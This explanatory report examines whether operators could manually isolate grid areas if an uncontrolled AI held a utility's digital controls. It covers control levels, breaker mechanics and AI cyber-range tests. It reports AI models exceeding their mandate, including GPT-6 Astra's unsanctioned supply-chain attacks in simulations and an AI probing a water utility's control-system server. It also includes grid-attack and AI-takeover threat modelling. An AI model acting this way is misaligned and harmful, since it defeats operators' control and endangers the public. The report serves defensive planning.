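# Whether people could still isolate a power grid or network sector if an AI held its digital controls

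## Isolation on a power grid and on a data network

Isolation means cutting an area, a site or a network off from the rest, so that no power crosses its boundary on a power grid and no data crosses it on a data network. Grid companies routinely isolate lines and districts for repairs or after a fault, mostly through computers. An operator in a control room selects a switch on a screen, and the switch opens many kilometres away. An AI outside human control that controlled these computers might block the operator's commands or move switches against the operator's wishes. How much people could still do depends on which links between the screen and the switch are software, and on what they want the isolation to achieve.

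### The grid and its controls

Power plants feed electricity into the transmission grid, the high-voltage lines that carry it over long distances. Distribution grids then deliver it at medium and low voltage to homes and businesses, and now also take in power from small solar and wind installations. Lines meet at substations, where transformers raise or lower the voltage. Substations can also contain switching, protection and control equipment, according to the EPA, the US environmental agency. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) describes a transmission system operator that runs the high-voltage network, distribution system operators that run the local ones, and separate owners for the power plants. A tie line, which joins two areas of a grid, may therefore have a different company at each end.

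Isolating part of a grid usually takes both a circuit breaker and a disconnector. The breaker can interrupt the full current of a working line and the much larger current of a short circuit. The disconnector leaves a visible gap in the circuit, so workers can see that the line is disconnected, but it generally cannot interrupt load current safely, because the current would keep flowing through the air as an arc. The breaker should therefore be opened before the disconnector. Snohomish PUD's *Transmission Switching Procedures (115kV)*, the rules of a public utility in Washington State, allow the utility's simplest disconnectors to break only the small current that an unloaded line draws, on sections of up to two miles. Its breakers may interrupt any load up to their rating. The utility also owns switches of intermediate types, some of which can interrupt load.

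Several layers of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run physical equipment, stand between these switches and the control room. The protection relay is closest to the breaker. It measures current, voltage or frequency locally and signals the breaker to open when a reading passes a limit. The US standards agency NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) explains that most such devices have their own programming and can act without instructions from the control centre. The substation also has a remote terminal unit (RTU), which passes commands down to the equipment and measurements back up.

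Control rooms monitor and operate this remote equipment through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). NIST describes a central control server linked to field devices by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite. In its example, the server collects readings at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. On top of SCADA, control rooms run an energy management system (EMS), software that analyses the state of the grid. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, says the purpose of an EMS is to keep operators aware of the situation and let them control devices remotely.

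Operators sometimes lose parts of the energy management system (EMS). As part of its advice on coping with lost functions, a NERC working group analysed 521 EMS events that companies had reported between October 2013 and April 2019. That experience is only partly useful here, because a failed system is easier to deal with than one that somebody else controls. NIST's list of possible incidents includes false information sent to operators, either to hide unauthorised changes or to provoke them into a wrong action.

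A power grid's digital controls can also depend on a single component. In *Procedural Generation of Communication Networks in Power Systems*, Weiss, Nordström and colleagues (2024) modelled a typical SCADA network in which all field devices reach the server through one communication front end. They write that an attacker who took over that front end could intercept or alter any command, or issue new ones.

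### One order to open a tie line

When an operator has to open a tie line so that a crew can repair it, people discuss the work first. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, expects transmission companies on both sides of its border to settle the switching details before the outage gets its final analysis and consent (PJM, 2025). Reliability coordinators, who oversee the wider region, approve the outage.

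In the SCADA program covered by the user guide *Controlling Devices*, for example, the operator then selects the breaker on an on-screen diagram of the substation, clicks "Trip", and clicks "Execute". Before any command leaves the control room, the program runs a series of checks and refuses the order if the breaker carries a safety tag, if somebody has put it under local control, or if another command to it is still pending.

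The command travels over the communication link to the RTU. The RTU usually verifies the command, carries it out and returns an acknowledgement, or returns a refusal if the command is invalid or impossible. *Sherlock* (2025), a dataset of simulated grid traffic for research on detecting intruders, follows this pattern. When the breaker opens, its new state goes back to the control room as a separate message, and the symbol on the operator's diagram changes.

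These checks guard against mistakes but do little against an impostor, because many older grid protocols cannot authenticate the sender. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues note that a forged message in such a protocol looks the same as a genuine one. Better authentication would fix this, but it would not help if the AI held the control centre, since its orders would come from the legitimate sender.

The rest of the job happens at the substation, and much of it is manual. Bonneville Power Administration's *Switching and Clearance Procedure* (2024) governs switching on a federal transmission network in the US Pacific Northwest. The worker on site, called a switchman, carries a written switching order and ticks off each step. The switchman checks the breaker's number against the order, reads the panel meters before and after the breaker operates, and must check that the breaker is open before operating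 a disconnector. At Snohomish PUD, where motors drive some line switches, the employee then uncouples the motor from the open switch, locks the switch and tags it. The company at the far end of the tie line follows its own procedure, and its dispatcher gives what Bonneville calls a terminal clearance, a formal assurance that the far end is open and will stay open until the other side releases the clearance.

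Utilities wrote these rules to protect line workers from electrocution, but they are also useful if an AI holds the grid's digital controls. Once a worker has uncoupled the motor and locked the switch, no remote command can close it. Until then, the state of the line depends on software, to a degree that varies with how much of the control system the AI holds.

Under Bonneville Power Administration's rules, switching normally needs permission from a dispatcher in the control room. But when life or property is in danger, any switchman may cut power to lines or equipment on his or her own judgement, and must involve the dispatcher as soon as practical. During trouble on the wider system, only the dispatcher may direct the return of equipment to service. The stricter rule for restoring power makes sense because wrongly closing a line can kill somebody, whereas wrongly opening one usually just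 leaves some customers without supply.

### Cutting power, making an island, cutting data

"Isolating" an area can mean shutting off its power, separating it from the grid so that it keeps running on its own, or cutting its computers' connections to the outside. People often treat these as the same thing, but they require different equipment and affect software running inside the area very differently.

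Cutting an area's power means opening every line that feeds it and making sure no generator inside keeps it powered. Ordinary computers without a battery then stop at once, but data centres generally keep running, as an event in Virginia showed. According to PJM, a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line in the north of the state out of service at 7:56 on the morning of 22 July 2026. The protection worked properly, but nearby data centres reacted to the disturbance by disconnecting from the grid and switching to generators on their own premises. They took 2,970 megawatts of load off the grid at first and then another 1,099. The total load on PJM's system fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts.

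Nobody at the utility had disconnected those customers. An earlier event of the same kind, in July 2024, involved about 1,500 megawatts. The American Public Power Association reported that the customers' own protection and controls had disconnected all of that load. NERC's *Incident Review* found that the data centres had moved it to backup power. Data Center Dynamics reported in *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* that the load stayed off the grid for hours, partly because many of the backup systems needed a person to switch them back after a run of faults.

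These power cuts were not deliberate, and the reports do not give the length of time the generators could have kept running. They do show that computing at such sites can continue without grid supply. To stop software there, somebody would also have to shut down the generators and batteries, or wait for the fuel to run out. By then, homes and water works on the same lines would already have lost power if they lacked backup. Cutting the power is therefore a poor way to stop a program in a well-equipped data centre, and it has no effect on a copy running somewhere else.

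A live island is a part of the grid that has separated from the rest and runs on its own generation. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania formed one on 8 February 2025, when they left the Russian-controlled system they had belonged to since Soviet times. Ukrainian News' *Three former Soviet republics now Baltic states officially disconnect* reports that they disconnected their tie lines in stages, starting with Lithuania's lines to Kaliningrad at about 6:40 and to Belarus at 7:30, then Latvia's to Russia at 8:00 and Estonia's about an hour later. LRT's *Baltics disconnect from Russian power grid, start isolated operation* (2025) puts the complete separation at 09:09. The three transmission operators then controlled the frequency themselves for about a day before joining the continental European grid, and consumers noticed nothing.

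The Baltic island still drew on outside power. LRT reports that links to Poland, Sweden and Finland helped to meet demand alongside local plants. The undersea cables to Sweden and Finland carry direct current, so they can transfer power without synchronising the grids' frequencies. The separation was also planned, and the operators controlled all of their digital systems, so it provides little evidence of how the same separation would go by hand.

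Islanding an area changes almost nothing for the software inside it, because the computers still have grid power and their data links still cross the boundary. Islanding can, however, keep an electrical disturbance on one side from spreading to the other. If an AI holds the area's control systems, separating the area protects its neighbours but leaves the AI in charge of a smaller live grid.

Cutting data links, by contrast, stops the messages but leaves the power on. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, published guidance on this with international partners in July 2026, using the example of an invented electricity transmission company that disconnects in five steps. The company first stops remote workers from reaching its operational technology (OT), then stops remote access from its own premises. Third, it cuts every connection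 between OT and other networks. It then cuts the less important links to other companies' OT and, finally, every remaining connection between its vital systems and the outside.

Isolation blocks commands from an AI running outside the boundary, but a program already inside keeps running with whatever instructions it has. The Australian Signals Directorate says only that isolation can disrupt an attacker, contain an incident and allow staff to rebuild compromised systems safely. The location of the cut therefore matters as much as whether it is complete. Disconnecting the company from the internet does not remove an AI from the control centre, and disconnecting the control centre from its substations takes remote control away from the human operators as well as the AI.

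Losing data links does not by itself cut off power. In March 2019, an attack repeatedly restarted firewalls at sPower, a US renewable energy company. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues report more than 12 hours of communication outages across Utah, Wyoming and California, which left operators unable to monitor 500 megawatts of generation. No customer lost power as a result.

### Opening a switch and keeping service going

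Here, "isolation" means only the cut itself. The Australian Signals Directorate uses the word for the ability to disconnect and then keep operating independently, which requires much more. In its guidance, the Directorate asks operators to list the customers who must not lose service, such as military sites, and to set a target for each in megawatts and power quality. It also warns that disconnecting will force staff into manual processes, perhaps for an extended period.

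One trained person can open a breaker in a single action, but supplying the people it cuts off takes continuous work, because generation has to match consumption from moment to moment or the frequency drifts. When the Virginia data centres disconnected from the grid in July 2026, PJM had to turn down power plants quickly and needed nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within its limit. The lost load was under 4 per cent of the total. On a small isolated grid, the same number of megawatts could be most of the demand. *Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia successfully disconnected from the Russian electricity grid* (Lithuania's Ministry of Energy, 2025) states that the more generation and consumption share one system, the less any single failure disturbs it. The Baltic states' move from one large grid to another, with a day operating alone in between, took more than 40 projects in four countries,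 including new lines, substations and control systems.

Some of this work is also too fast for people. NIST observes that humans may be unable to meet the timing requirements of certain processes reliably, which makes automatic controllers necessary. A crew that can separate a district from the grid by hand may still need trustworthy automatic equipment to keep the district supplied with electricity.

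If the balance fails, the island loses power, and reopening or reclosing switches will not restore it. It then needs black start, which Idaho National Laboratory defines as the ability of certain generators to restart independently and re-energise the system around them. An area without such generators stays dark until somebody reconnects it to a live grid or brings some in.

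## Which control systems an AI could hold

What operators could still isolate by remote command depends on which of the grid company's computers the AI holds. The table lists four levels of control, each of which includes everything in the rows above it. The management plane, in the last row, is the set of accounts, links and software that engineers use to configure network equipment.

| Level | What the AI holds | What operators still have |
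|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office IT: e-mail, work orders, drawings, staff records | The control room, every substation, telephones and radios |
| 2 | Also the control centre: SCADA and EMS | Relays that act on their own measurements, controls inside the substations, telephones and radios for sending crews |
| 3 | Also substation devices: relays and RTUs | Switches that a person can work by hand, telephones and radios |
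| 4 | Also the management plane and staff communications | Switches worked by hand, cables that a person can unplug, printed orders, messages carried in person |

At level 1, the control room can still open any line, but crews sent out could have trouble getting the drawings, key lists and telephone numbers they need, because companies commonly keep these on office computers. At level 2, remote isolation is no longer dependable because the AI can block commands and falsify the operators' screens. At level 3, the electronic panel at the substation may not respond to a crew either. At level 4, it is hard to tell the crew where to go, and network engineers can no longer close a data link by command.

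A real intrusion would be more uneven. An AI might control the telephones but no relays, or the relays in only ten of three hundred substations.

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an AI held a grid's controls against its operators. The evidence on each level comes from simulations, intrusions that people carried out with AI tools, and expert estimates.

### Office networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the most relevant test of level 1 on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that testers can let a model attack freely. It imitates the computers of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and, despite its name, has nothing to do with electricity.

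AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Earlier AISI ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had none. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, protection software on the machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it. Its goal was to gain administrator control of the research section, and AISI gave it no further guidance.

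GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

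The test had several limits. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict these models in public use. Nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alarms. One Windows security feature was off, and the software updates dated from before September 2026. A mistake in a router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as internal and reach protected services without first taking over the outer machines. The network was small, with no real users, cloud services or old equipment.

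Some of these limits matter less for a utility facing an AI outside human control, because safeguards would presumably have failed already, and old equipment and real users tend to add weaknesses. The lack of defenders is a more serious limit, although real defenders also miss intrusions. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that, in test attacks, CISA, the US cyber security agency, gained wide control of the office networks at two infrastructure organisations. Only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

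Results on real products are lower. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers attempts to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top class, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14 to 17 per cent in each of the three lower classes. Level 1 is therefore plausible today at a company with ordinary defences, but much less certain at a well-guarded one.

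### From the office to the control room

Moving from office IT into operational technology is a separate step, and the tests of it are older and easier. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system. The Decoder, a technology news site, explained that the model got stuck in the office part of the simulation, so the attempt did not measure its skill with industrial equipment. By mid-May a newer version had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so, according to an AISI post quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The April tests had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

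The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built a testbed closer to the grid. Stormbreaker, introduced in *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), tests AI models in simulated power systems. Users can change one component at a time, such as the model's instructions, its tools or the environment, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario harder until the model fails. Utilities could use these tests to learn how close a model gets to reaching their switches, but the July 2026 announcement contains no results.

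In the closest real case, intruders used Anthropic's Claude for much of the technical work in attacks on several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. One target was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, recounts that the intruders entered the utility's office network and then asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked the offices to the industrial systems and identified it as important, although nobody had told it to look for one. It then tried many passwords on the server, but all of them failed. Dragos found no sign that the intruders ever reached the controls.

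Dragos concluded that the real intrusions it investigated did not involve AI capable of disrupting infrastructure on its own. This is limited evidence that level 2 is harder than level 1. One password screen stopped the attempt in Monterrey, which took place months before OpenAI's newest models existed.

Some researchers think the main obstacle is instead a lack of knowledge about the machinery. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Kaspersky found many attempts on industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Few attackers reach the machines, and fewer understand them well enough to break them.

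That obstacle does more to prevent damage than to prevent a lockout. In one of the cases, an attacker locked a food plant's operators out of the central controller by changing its credentials, which took no special understanding of the process. An AI might need little knowledge of electricity just to keep operators out of a control centre, but it would need a great deal to run the grid or wreck it selectively.

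Estimates from before these results assumed highly capable attackers. In one scenario from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), attackers who are among the world's leading cyber-capable institutions cross from office IT into the controls of a US distribution utility with about 500,000 customers. A larger version, aimed at the wider grid, cuts off about a million customers.

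People chose the target in all of these scenarios and in Monterrey, but an AI outside human control would have to begin such an intrusion itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* urges policymakers to ask what a capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and constraints that do not fully hold. Simulations provide some evidence. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Nobody has shown a model doing this to a utility.

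### Substation devices and staff communications

Level 3 depends on flaws in small, specialised computers, and AI has become good at finding them. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) covers weaknesses in the embedded software of connected devices. Relays and RTUs also run embedded software, and utilities are slow to replace or update them.

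A flaw in one product gives access only to the substations that use it, and a large utility owns devices of many makes and ages. An AI that already held the control centre would have an easier way in where engineers can change relay settings over the network, because it could use the same connection. Level 3 is therefore more likely to follow from level 2 than to be reached one substation at a time, and it would probably be incomplete.

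At level 4, AI tools have already helped attackers reach the accounts that office communications depend on. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, an article by the security consultant Patrick Miller, summarises an October 2026 Microsoft report. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used an AI attack tool to try sign-ins at more than 2,250 organisations, making 2,900 attempts a minute. In several cases the group had privileged access to cloud systems in under three hours. A utility that runs its e-mail, calls and staff accounts through one cloud service could lose them all at once.

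Some communications might still work, because public mobile networks, satellite telephones and a utility's own radio system usually run on separate equipment, and an AI would have to take over or jam each of them. Of the four levels, a complete level 4 has the least evidence.

### Many utilities at once

Holding one company's controls is a smaller task than blacking out a country. In July 2026, the AI policy research organisation GovAI published Matthew van der Merwe's report *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which examines the larger task. Van der Merwe estimates that a grid attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of economic damage. That is about ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

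An attacker could try to reach that total by physically damaging critical equipment, or by starting a cascading blackout and then keeping the power off. Starting the blackout may be quicker than sustaining it. In *Weathering the Storm*, a study for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Stockton (2026) notes that uncontrolled blackouts can spread across connected grids in seconds, as happened in the United States in 2003 and on the Iberian Peninsula in 2025. Keeping the power off for a week would mean defeating the people trying to restore it, in many places at once.

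Van der Merwe found no single narrow technical bottleneck on either path. In the report's analysis, the limit on an attacker is the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Van der Merwe therefore considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for costly precautions designed only for that scenario. An AI that let unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably pose worse dangers in other fields. Attacks causing $10 billion of damage look distinctly easier and may be a more useful threshold.

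The report is about people misusing AI, but an AI that ran many copies of itself might avoid much of the coordination problem. A human team has to recruit and brief specialists in office networks, industrial controls and power engineering, and keep them quiet. Each copy of a model has the same skills, and copies can work in parallel. At the median cost that AISI measured for GPT-6.2 Astra, 300 intrusions would cost about $50,000 in computing. Intrusions into real utilities would cost more, but even a hundredfold increase would bring the total to only about $5 million.

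*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI programs could search for weaknesses without tiring and coordinate assaults on several targets at once. Recent attacks partly support this. According to Ampyx Cyber, CISA said in November 2026 that AI attack tools were changing the speed and scale of attacks, while the tactics and the weaknesses stayed the same.

Self-spreading programs need hardly any coordination. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage, respectively. But both destroyed or locked data on the computers they infected, which is much simpler than holding hundreds of control systems and using them together.

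Trying passwords at 2,250 organisations takes little coordination, since each attempt can fail without harming the rest. But a grid attack of the kind van der Merwe describes needs many intrusions to stay hidden until the same moment. If each had a 99 per cent chance of going unnoticed, independently of the others, a hundred would all go unnoticed only about 37 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent each, the figure falls below 1 per cent. The attack could still succeed if it lost some targets, but a single discovery might lead other utilities to disconnect. The NCSC describes the tools' activity as noisy, which makes them easy to notice for now, but it expects them to become stealthier.

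Copies of one model also share its errors, so if one copy is wrong about how a type of relay works, the others will be too. A defender who learns to recognise one copy has a good chance of recognising the others. An AI outside human control would also have to obtain and keep the computers its copies run on.

Running many copies of an AI would probably remove most of the shortage of skilled staff and some of the difficulty of timing, but it would help less with avoiding detection or handling differences between sites. The difficulty of attacking many sites hardly applies to isolating one area, because an AI that held a single control centre could send commands to every substation connected to it without attacking each one.

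### When operators hand over authority

The company could also install an AI in its control room, in which case the AI would not need to break in. If the AI had permission to send switching commands, it would start at level 2.

Published accounts describe more modest uses. CSIS's *AI for the Grid*, a September 2025 analysis from a Washington research institute, cites surveys of grid operators by the International Energy Agency. Seventy per cent reported using AI for asset management and planning, and 54 per cent for developing the grid, but only 23 per cent used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators were sceptical of relying on it for critical decisions and preferred software that advises them. CSIS says AI tools in the electricity industry are still at the pilot stage.

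Official guidance is similar. In February 2026, Idaho National Laboratory published a guide for utilities, the *Cognito Framework Workbook* by Jones, Stewart and colleagues. It treats AI as an analytical assistant that supports human judgement and does not replace operational expertise. Utilities choose from a catalogue that sorts possible uses into four classes by how serious their consequences are, then select safeguards to match. The guide is voluntary, so it does not prevent a company from giving AI a larger role.

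An AI that only advises operators, and cannot open a breaker itself, can still lead them to open the wrong one. CSIS warns that such tools are opaque, which makes their output hard to check before operators make system-wide changes. Checking is hardest during a disturbance, when there is little time. Stockton expects AI-supported simulations to help operators assess emergencies and choose a response. He also warns that attackers may disrupt the sensors and data links that show the state of the grid. A tool that receives false measurements could give bad advice even if nobody has tampered with the tool itself.

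Requiring a person to approve each switching order keeps a barrier that an attacker cannot remove through software alone. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that human operators of critical systems in general stand between an attacker and the physical effect, and help the system recover afterwards. Replacing them with AI components may make attacks easier and recovery harder. The barrier weakens if operators get used to approving whatever the AI suggests.

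Companies may delegate real control to AI sooner outside the control room than inside it, for example in virtual power plants. A virtual power plant is software that manages many small devices, such as rooftop solar panels, car chargers and home batteries, as if they were one power station. CSIS argues that only recent advances in AI make it possible to coordinate thousands or millions of these devices in real time. It cites a US Department of Energy projection that virtual power plants could meet 10 to 20 per cent of peak demand by 2030. NLR, a US energy laboratory, is researching autonomous systems for the same kind of equipment.

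An AI in charge of a virtual power plant could change how much power an area produces and consumes while people were trying to separate that area and keep it supplied, though it could not open or close a tie line. Crews could not stop the AI on site, because they would have to visit a million homes.

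## How a circuit breaker receives its order and how a person can open it

Unlike home batteries, the circuit breakers on an area's boundary are few, and their locations are known. A person at a breaker can usually open it without a computer, because the last part of the chain between the control room and the breaker is mechanical. Keeping it open is harder and depends more on the substation's design.

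### From the screen to the trip coil

*Substation Circuit Breaker SCADA Cut-Over* (Stokes, 2018) describes the control path of one breaker as a crew moved it to a new SCADA system. The dispatcher's order starts at a computer console and travels by optical fibre to a network hub in the substation, then by Ethernet cable to the RTU. Copper wires then carry it through a terminal panel to the breaker.

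This path is digital as far as the RTU, and a small fault can block it. When the crew powered up the new RTU, the dispatcher could not reach it, although the fibre was sound. Somebody had to log in to the hub and change one port's settings. Intruders can do worse to such equipment. Whitehead, Owens and colleagues (2016) report in *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* that attackers in 2015 corrupted the built-in software of communication converters in Ukrainian substations, and that the manufacturer could not repair them.

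The order leaves the RTU as an electric current. In an older, hard-wired substation, the RTU closes a small contact that connects the station battery to the breaker's trip coil. TestGuy's *Circuit Breaker Control Schematic Explained*, a guide for electrical technicians, describes this coil as a simple solenoid, a coil of wire that moves a metal plunger when current flows. The plunger releases a latch, and the breaker opens. Engineers call the path from the battery to the coil the trip circuit.

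The protection relay and the control switch on a panel in the substation building also have contacts that can complete the same circuit. A person who turns that switch sends battery current straight to the coil, bypassing the control centre, the fibre and the RTU. The switch still needs a charged battery and intact wiring.

Newer substations have more computers in this path. A gateway may replace the RTU and translate the control centre's messages for the substation's own network. A bay controller, which runs the equipment for one line, then checks the interlocks before it energises the coil. Interlocks are conditions that must be met before a switch may move. For example, a disconnector must not open while its breaker is closed. One device often serves as both bay controller and protection relay.

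### From the latch to the contacts

The trip coil supplies hardly any of the force that opens a breaker. GE's *SF6 circuit-breaker GL317* (2017) describes a high-voltage model in which a latch holds back a compressed spring. When the latch releases, the spring turns the main shaft through 60 degrees and pulls the contacts apart. Each closing operation compresses the spring again, so a closed breaker already holds the energy it needs to open.

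A hand lever on the mechanism releases the same latch as the coil. GE allows staff to operate the mechanism directly during commissioning and when there is no auxiliary power. There is no software between the lever and the latch, and the lever needs no battery, so it should work at all four levels of control.

Medium-voltage breakers have similar arrangements. On the Siemens outdoor breaker described in *Types SDV-R and SDV-R-AR distribution circuit breakers*, a person can press an "open" button on the mechanism if the control supply has failed. The breaker also has a red trip knob on the outside of its enclosure. Opening some other medium-voltage breakers requires a separate emergency lever once the supply has been off for a few minutes, so a crew would have to know where the utility keeps it.

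Using the lever removes some safeguards. GE warns that its hand levers override the electrical interlocks, and it forbids operating the breaker when the gas inside is below a minimum pressure. The gas, sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), puts out the arc that forms between the contacts. At the substation Stokes describes, the RTU locks the breaker out when the gas runs low. A mechanical lever would bypass this kind of electrical lockout, so the person has to read the pressure gauge first.

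The GE breaker also has a separate spring mechanism for each of its three poles, and each pole switches one phase conductor of the line. An electrical order opens all three poles at once. One person using the levers would have to open them one at a time, and in the meantime the line would carry current on only one or two conductors. A crew therefore has good reason to try the panel switch first and use the levers only if it fails.

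### When the selector is an input to software

Most breakers have a local/remote selector, mainly to prevent accidents. The manual for *NXAIR*, a range of medium-voltage switchgear, says the selector stops people from operating a panel locally and centrally at the same time. In a hard-wired substation, the selector can do this by opening a contact in the wires that carry remote commands, so no message from the control centre can get through while the contact is open.

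Designers do not always include a local/remote selector. The relay manual *MiCOM P741, P742, P743* shows the relay's control outputs passing through one, but says that where a utility does not need this feature, the same output contact can serve both remote commands and protection trips. A crew at a substation wired with this shared contact could not disconnect the remote command without also disconnecting the relay's automatic trip.

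A fully digital substation replaces most control wiring with network messages that follow IEC 61850, an international standard for communication between substation devices. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues distinguish messages that use ordinary internet protocols from faster ones, such as GOOSE, that travel directly over the local Ethernet. In a typical design, a relay orders a trip by sending a GOOSE message to a small computer beside the breaker, which energises the trip coil. The coil, latch and spring are the same as in an older substation, but most of the contacts and wires that a person could have worked by hand are gone.

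The selector may then be just another signal that a program reads. In the ABB relay covered by *Line differential protection RED650 2.2 IEC*, the breaker function reads the selector's position, local or remote, from a single binary input. When the selector is at local, the function rejects every command to move the breaker, including trips from the protection functions. The same software can also block opening and closing commands separately.

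How much a crew can rely on such a selector depends on the AI's level of control. If the AI holds only the control centre (level 2), the relay's program is intact, and turning the switch to local should block remote commands. If the AI can change the relay's program or settings (level 3), the program may ignore the switch. With this relay, selecting local on a working line could also disable the line's automatic trip, so the breaker should not stay closed for long with the switch in local.

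"Local" control may involve a computer. GE's *MiCOM P40* lists the relay's menu, hotkeys and function keys as local control. On one type of Schneider Electric switchgear, each breaker has a physical local/remote selector on its front panel, but the monitoring screen also has a digital "Nearby Mode" switch. Changing that switch requires a login with the right permissions, so the crew could not change it if the AI had deleted or altered their accounts.

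Interlocks raise the same difficulty. In older equipment they are often contacts or trapped keys that a person can inspect. In a digital substation, software may use the positions that other devices report to decide whether an operation is safe, so a false report could make it refuse a safe operation or permit a dangerous one. Overriding the interlocks is possible but slow. *Operational and Safety Switching* (2023), the switching rules of the British transmission company National Grid, treats it as potentially high-risk work. Outside an area that is already isolated, two people with special authorisation must each receive the same instruction, inspect the equipment and agree that the operation is safe.

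At level 3, a crew in a hard-wired substation can use the panel switch or the lever, while a crew in a fully digital one may have only the lever. Many utilities own both kinds, and some substations combine old and new equipment. The substation Stokes describes dates from the 1950s and now has a fibre link and a network hub, but a lineman can still open and close its breaker on site.

### Why a disconnector cannot do the breaker's work

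The GE breaker uses the heat of the arc between its parting contacts to raise the gas pressure. It releases the gas in a blast just before the alternating current passes through zero, which the current does 100 times a second on a 50 hertz grid. The arc goes out when the current reaches zero, and the gas keeps it from restarting.

An ordinary disconnector opens in air and has no such blast. Its arc can last and stretch to the next conductor or the steel frame, causing a short circuit close to the person at the handle. Opening it gently does not help. *UFC 3-560-01*, a US military manual on electrical safety, calls inching dangerous and prohibits it. Inching means easing the disconnector open little by little in the belief that there is no load current.

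Snohomish PUD has several types of intermediate switch. A high-speed type can break the charging current of up to 20 miles of unloaded line. Another type can open a loop, where the current has a second route, but is not allowed to disconnect load. Of these types, only the load interrupter may open a loaded line, up to its rating. The types can look very similar to someone who doesn't know them, so the crew needs the utility's list, ideally on paper.

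National Grid's 2025 edition of *Operational and Safety Switching* also lets staff open certain disconnectors, which it calls isolators, while current is flowing if a parallel path is closed. The current then moves to that path, and little voltage appears across the opening gap. The control engineer must first check the parallel path, and the person on site confirms it by eye where practicable. This helps staff rearrange a substation but not cut off an area, because the area's last connection has no parallel path.

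### If the breaker stays closed

A breaker may fail to open because its mechanism has jammed, or the crew may consider it unsafe to open because its gas is low. Under National Grid's rules, nobody may operate equipment that shows signs of distress, and everyone must keep clear of it. Staff then switch other equipment to take the faulty item out of service without operating it again.

On a tie line, the simplest alternative is to open the breaker at the far end. Opening either end stops power from crossing the boundary, although the line stays live from the end that is still closed. If another company controls the far end and the AI does not hold that company's control centre, operators there could be telephoned and could open their breaker remotely before any crew reached the faulty one.

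If the far end is not available, the crew can cut the supply upstream. A faulty breaker usually connects its line to a busbar, a set of heavy conductors that joins several lines inside the substation. Opening every other breaker that feeds the busbar removes the supply from that side. Everything else on the busbar also loses power, so this is far more disruptive than opening one line. Once both sides of the faulty breaker are dead, the crew can safely open the disconnectors next to it and then restore the rest of the busbar.

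Utilities already use this approach. If a breaker keeps leaking gas, the RTU that Stokes describes is programmed to isolate it with other devices before it becomes unreliable. When a substation lacks a suitable switch of its own, Snohomish PUD's *Substation Switching Procedures* advise first opening the transmission breakers that feed it, so the transformer is dead before anyone opens the hand-operated switch. *UFC 3-560-01* requires an upstream device to cut the power before anyone operates an oil-filled switch at close range, because a fault in the switch can kill the operator.

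### How an open breaker can close again

When a crew opens a breaker by hand, the circuit may not stay isolated for long, because the mechanism normally keeps enough energy to close the breaker again. ABB's *OVB VBF outdoor live tank vacuum breaker*, for example, can open, close and open again without recharging, and its motor compresses the closing spring in less than 15 seconds. Switching off the motor after the breaker has opened does not remove the energy already in the spring. A closing command from the control centre could therefore reclose the breaker as soon as the crew lets go of the lever.

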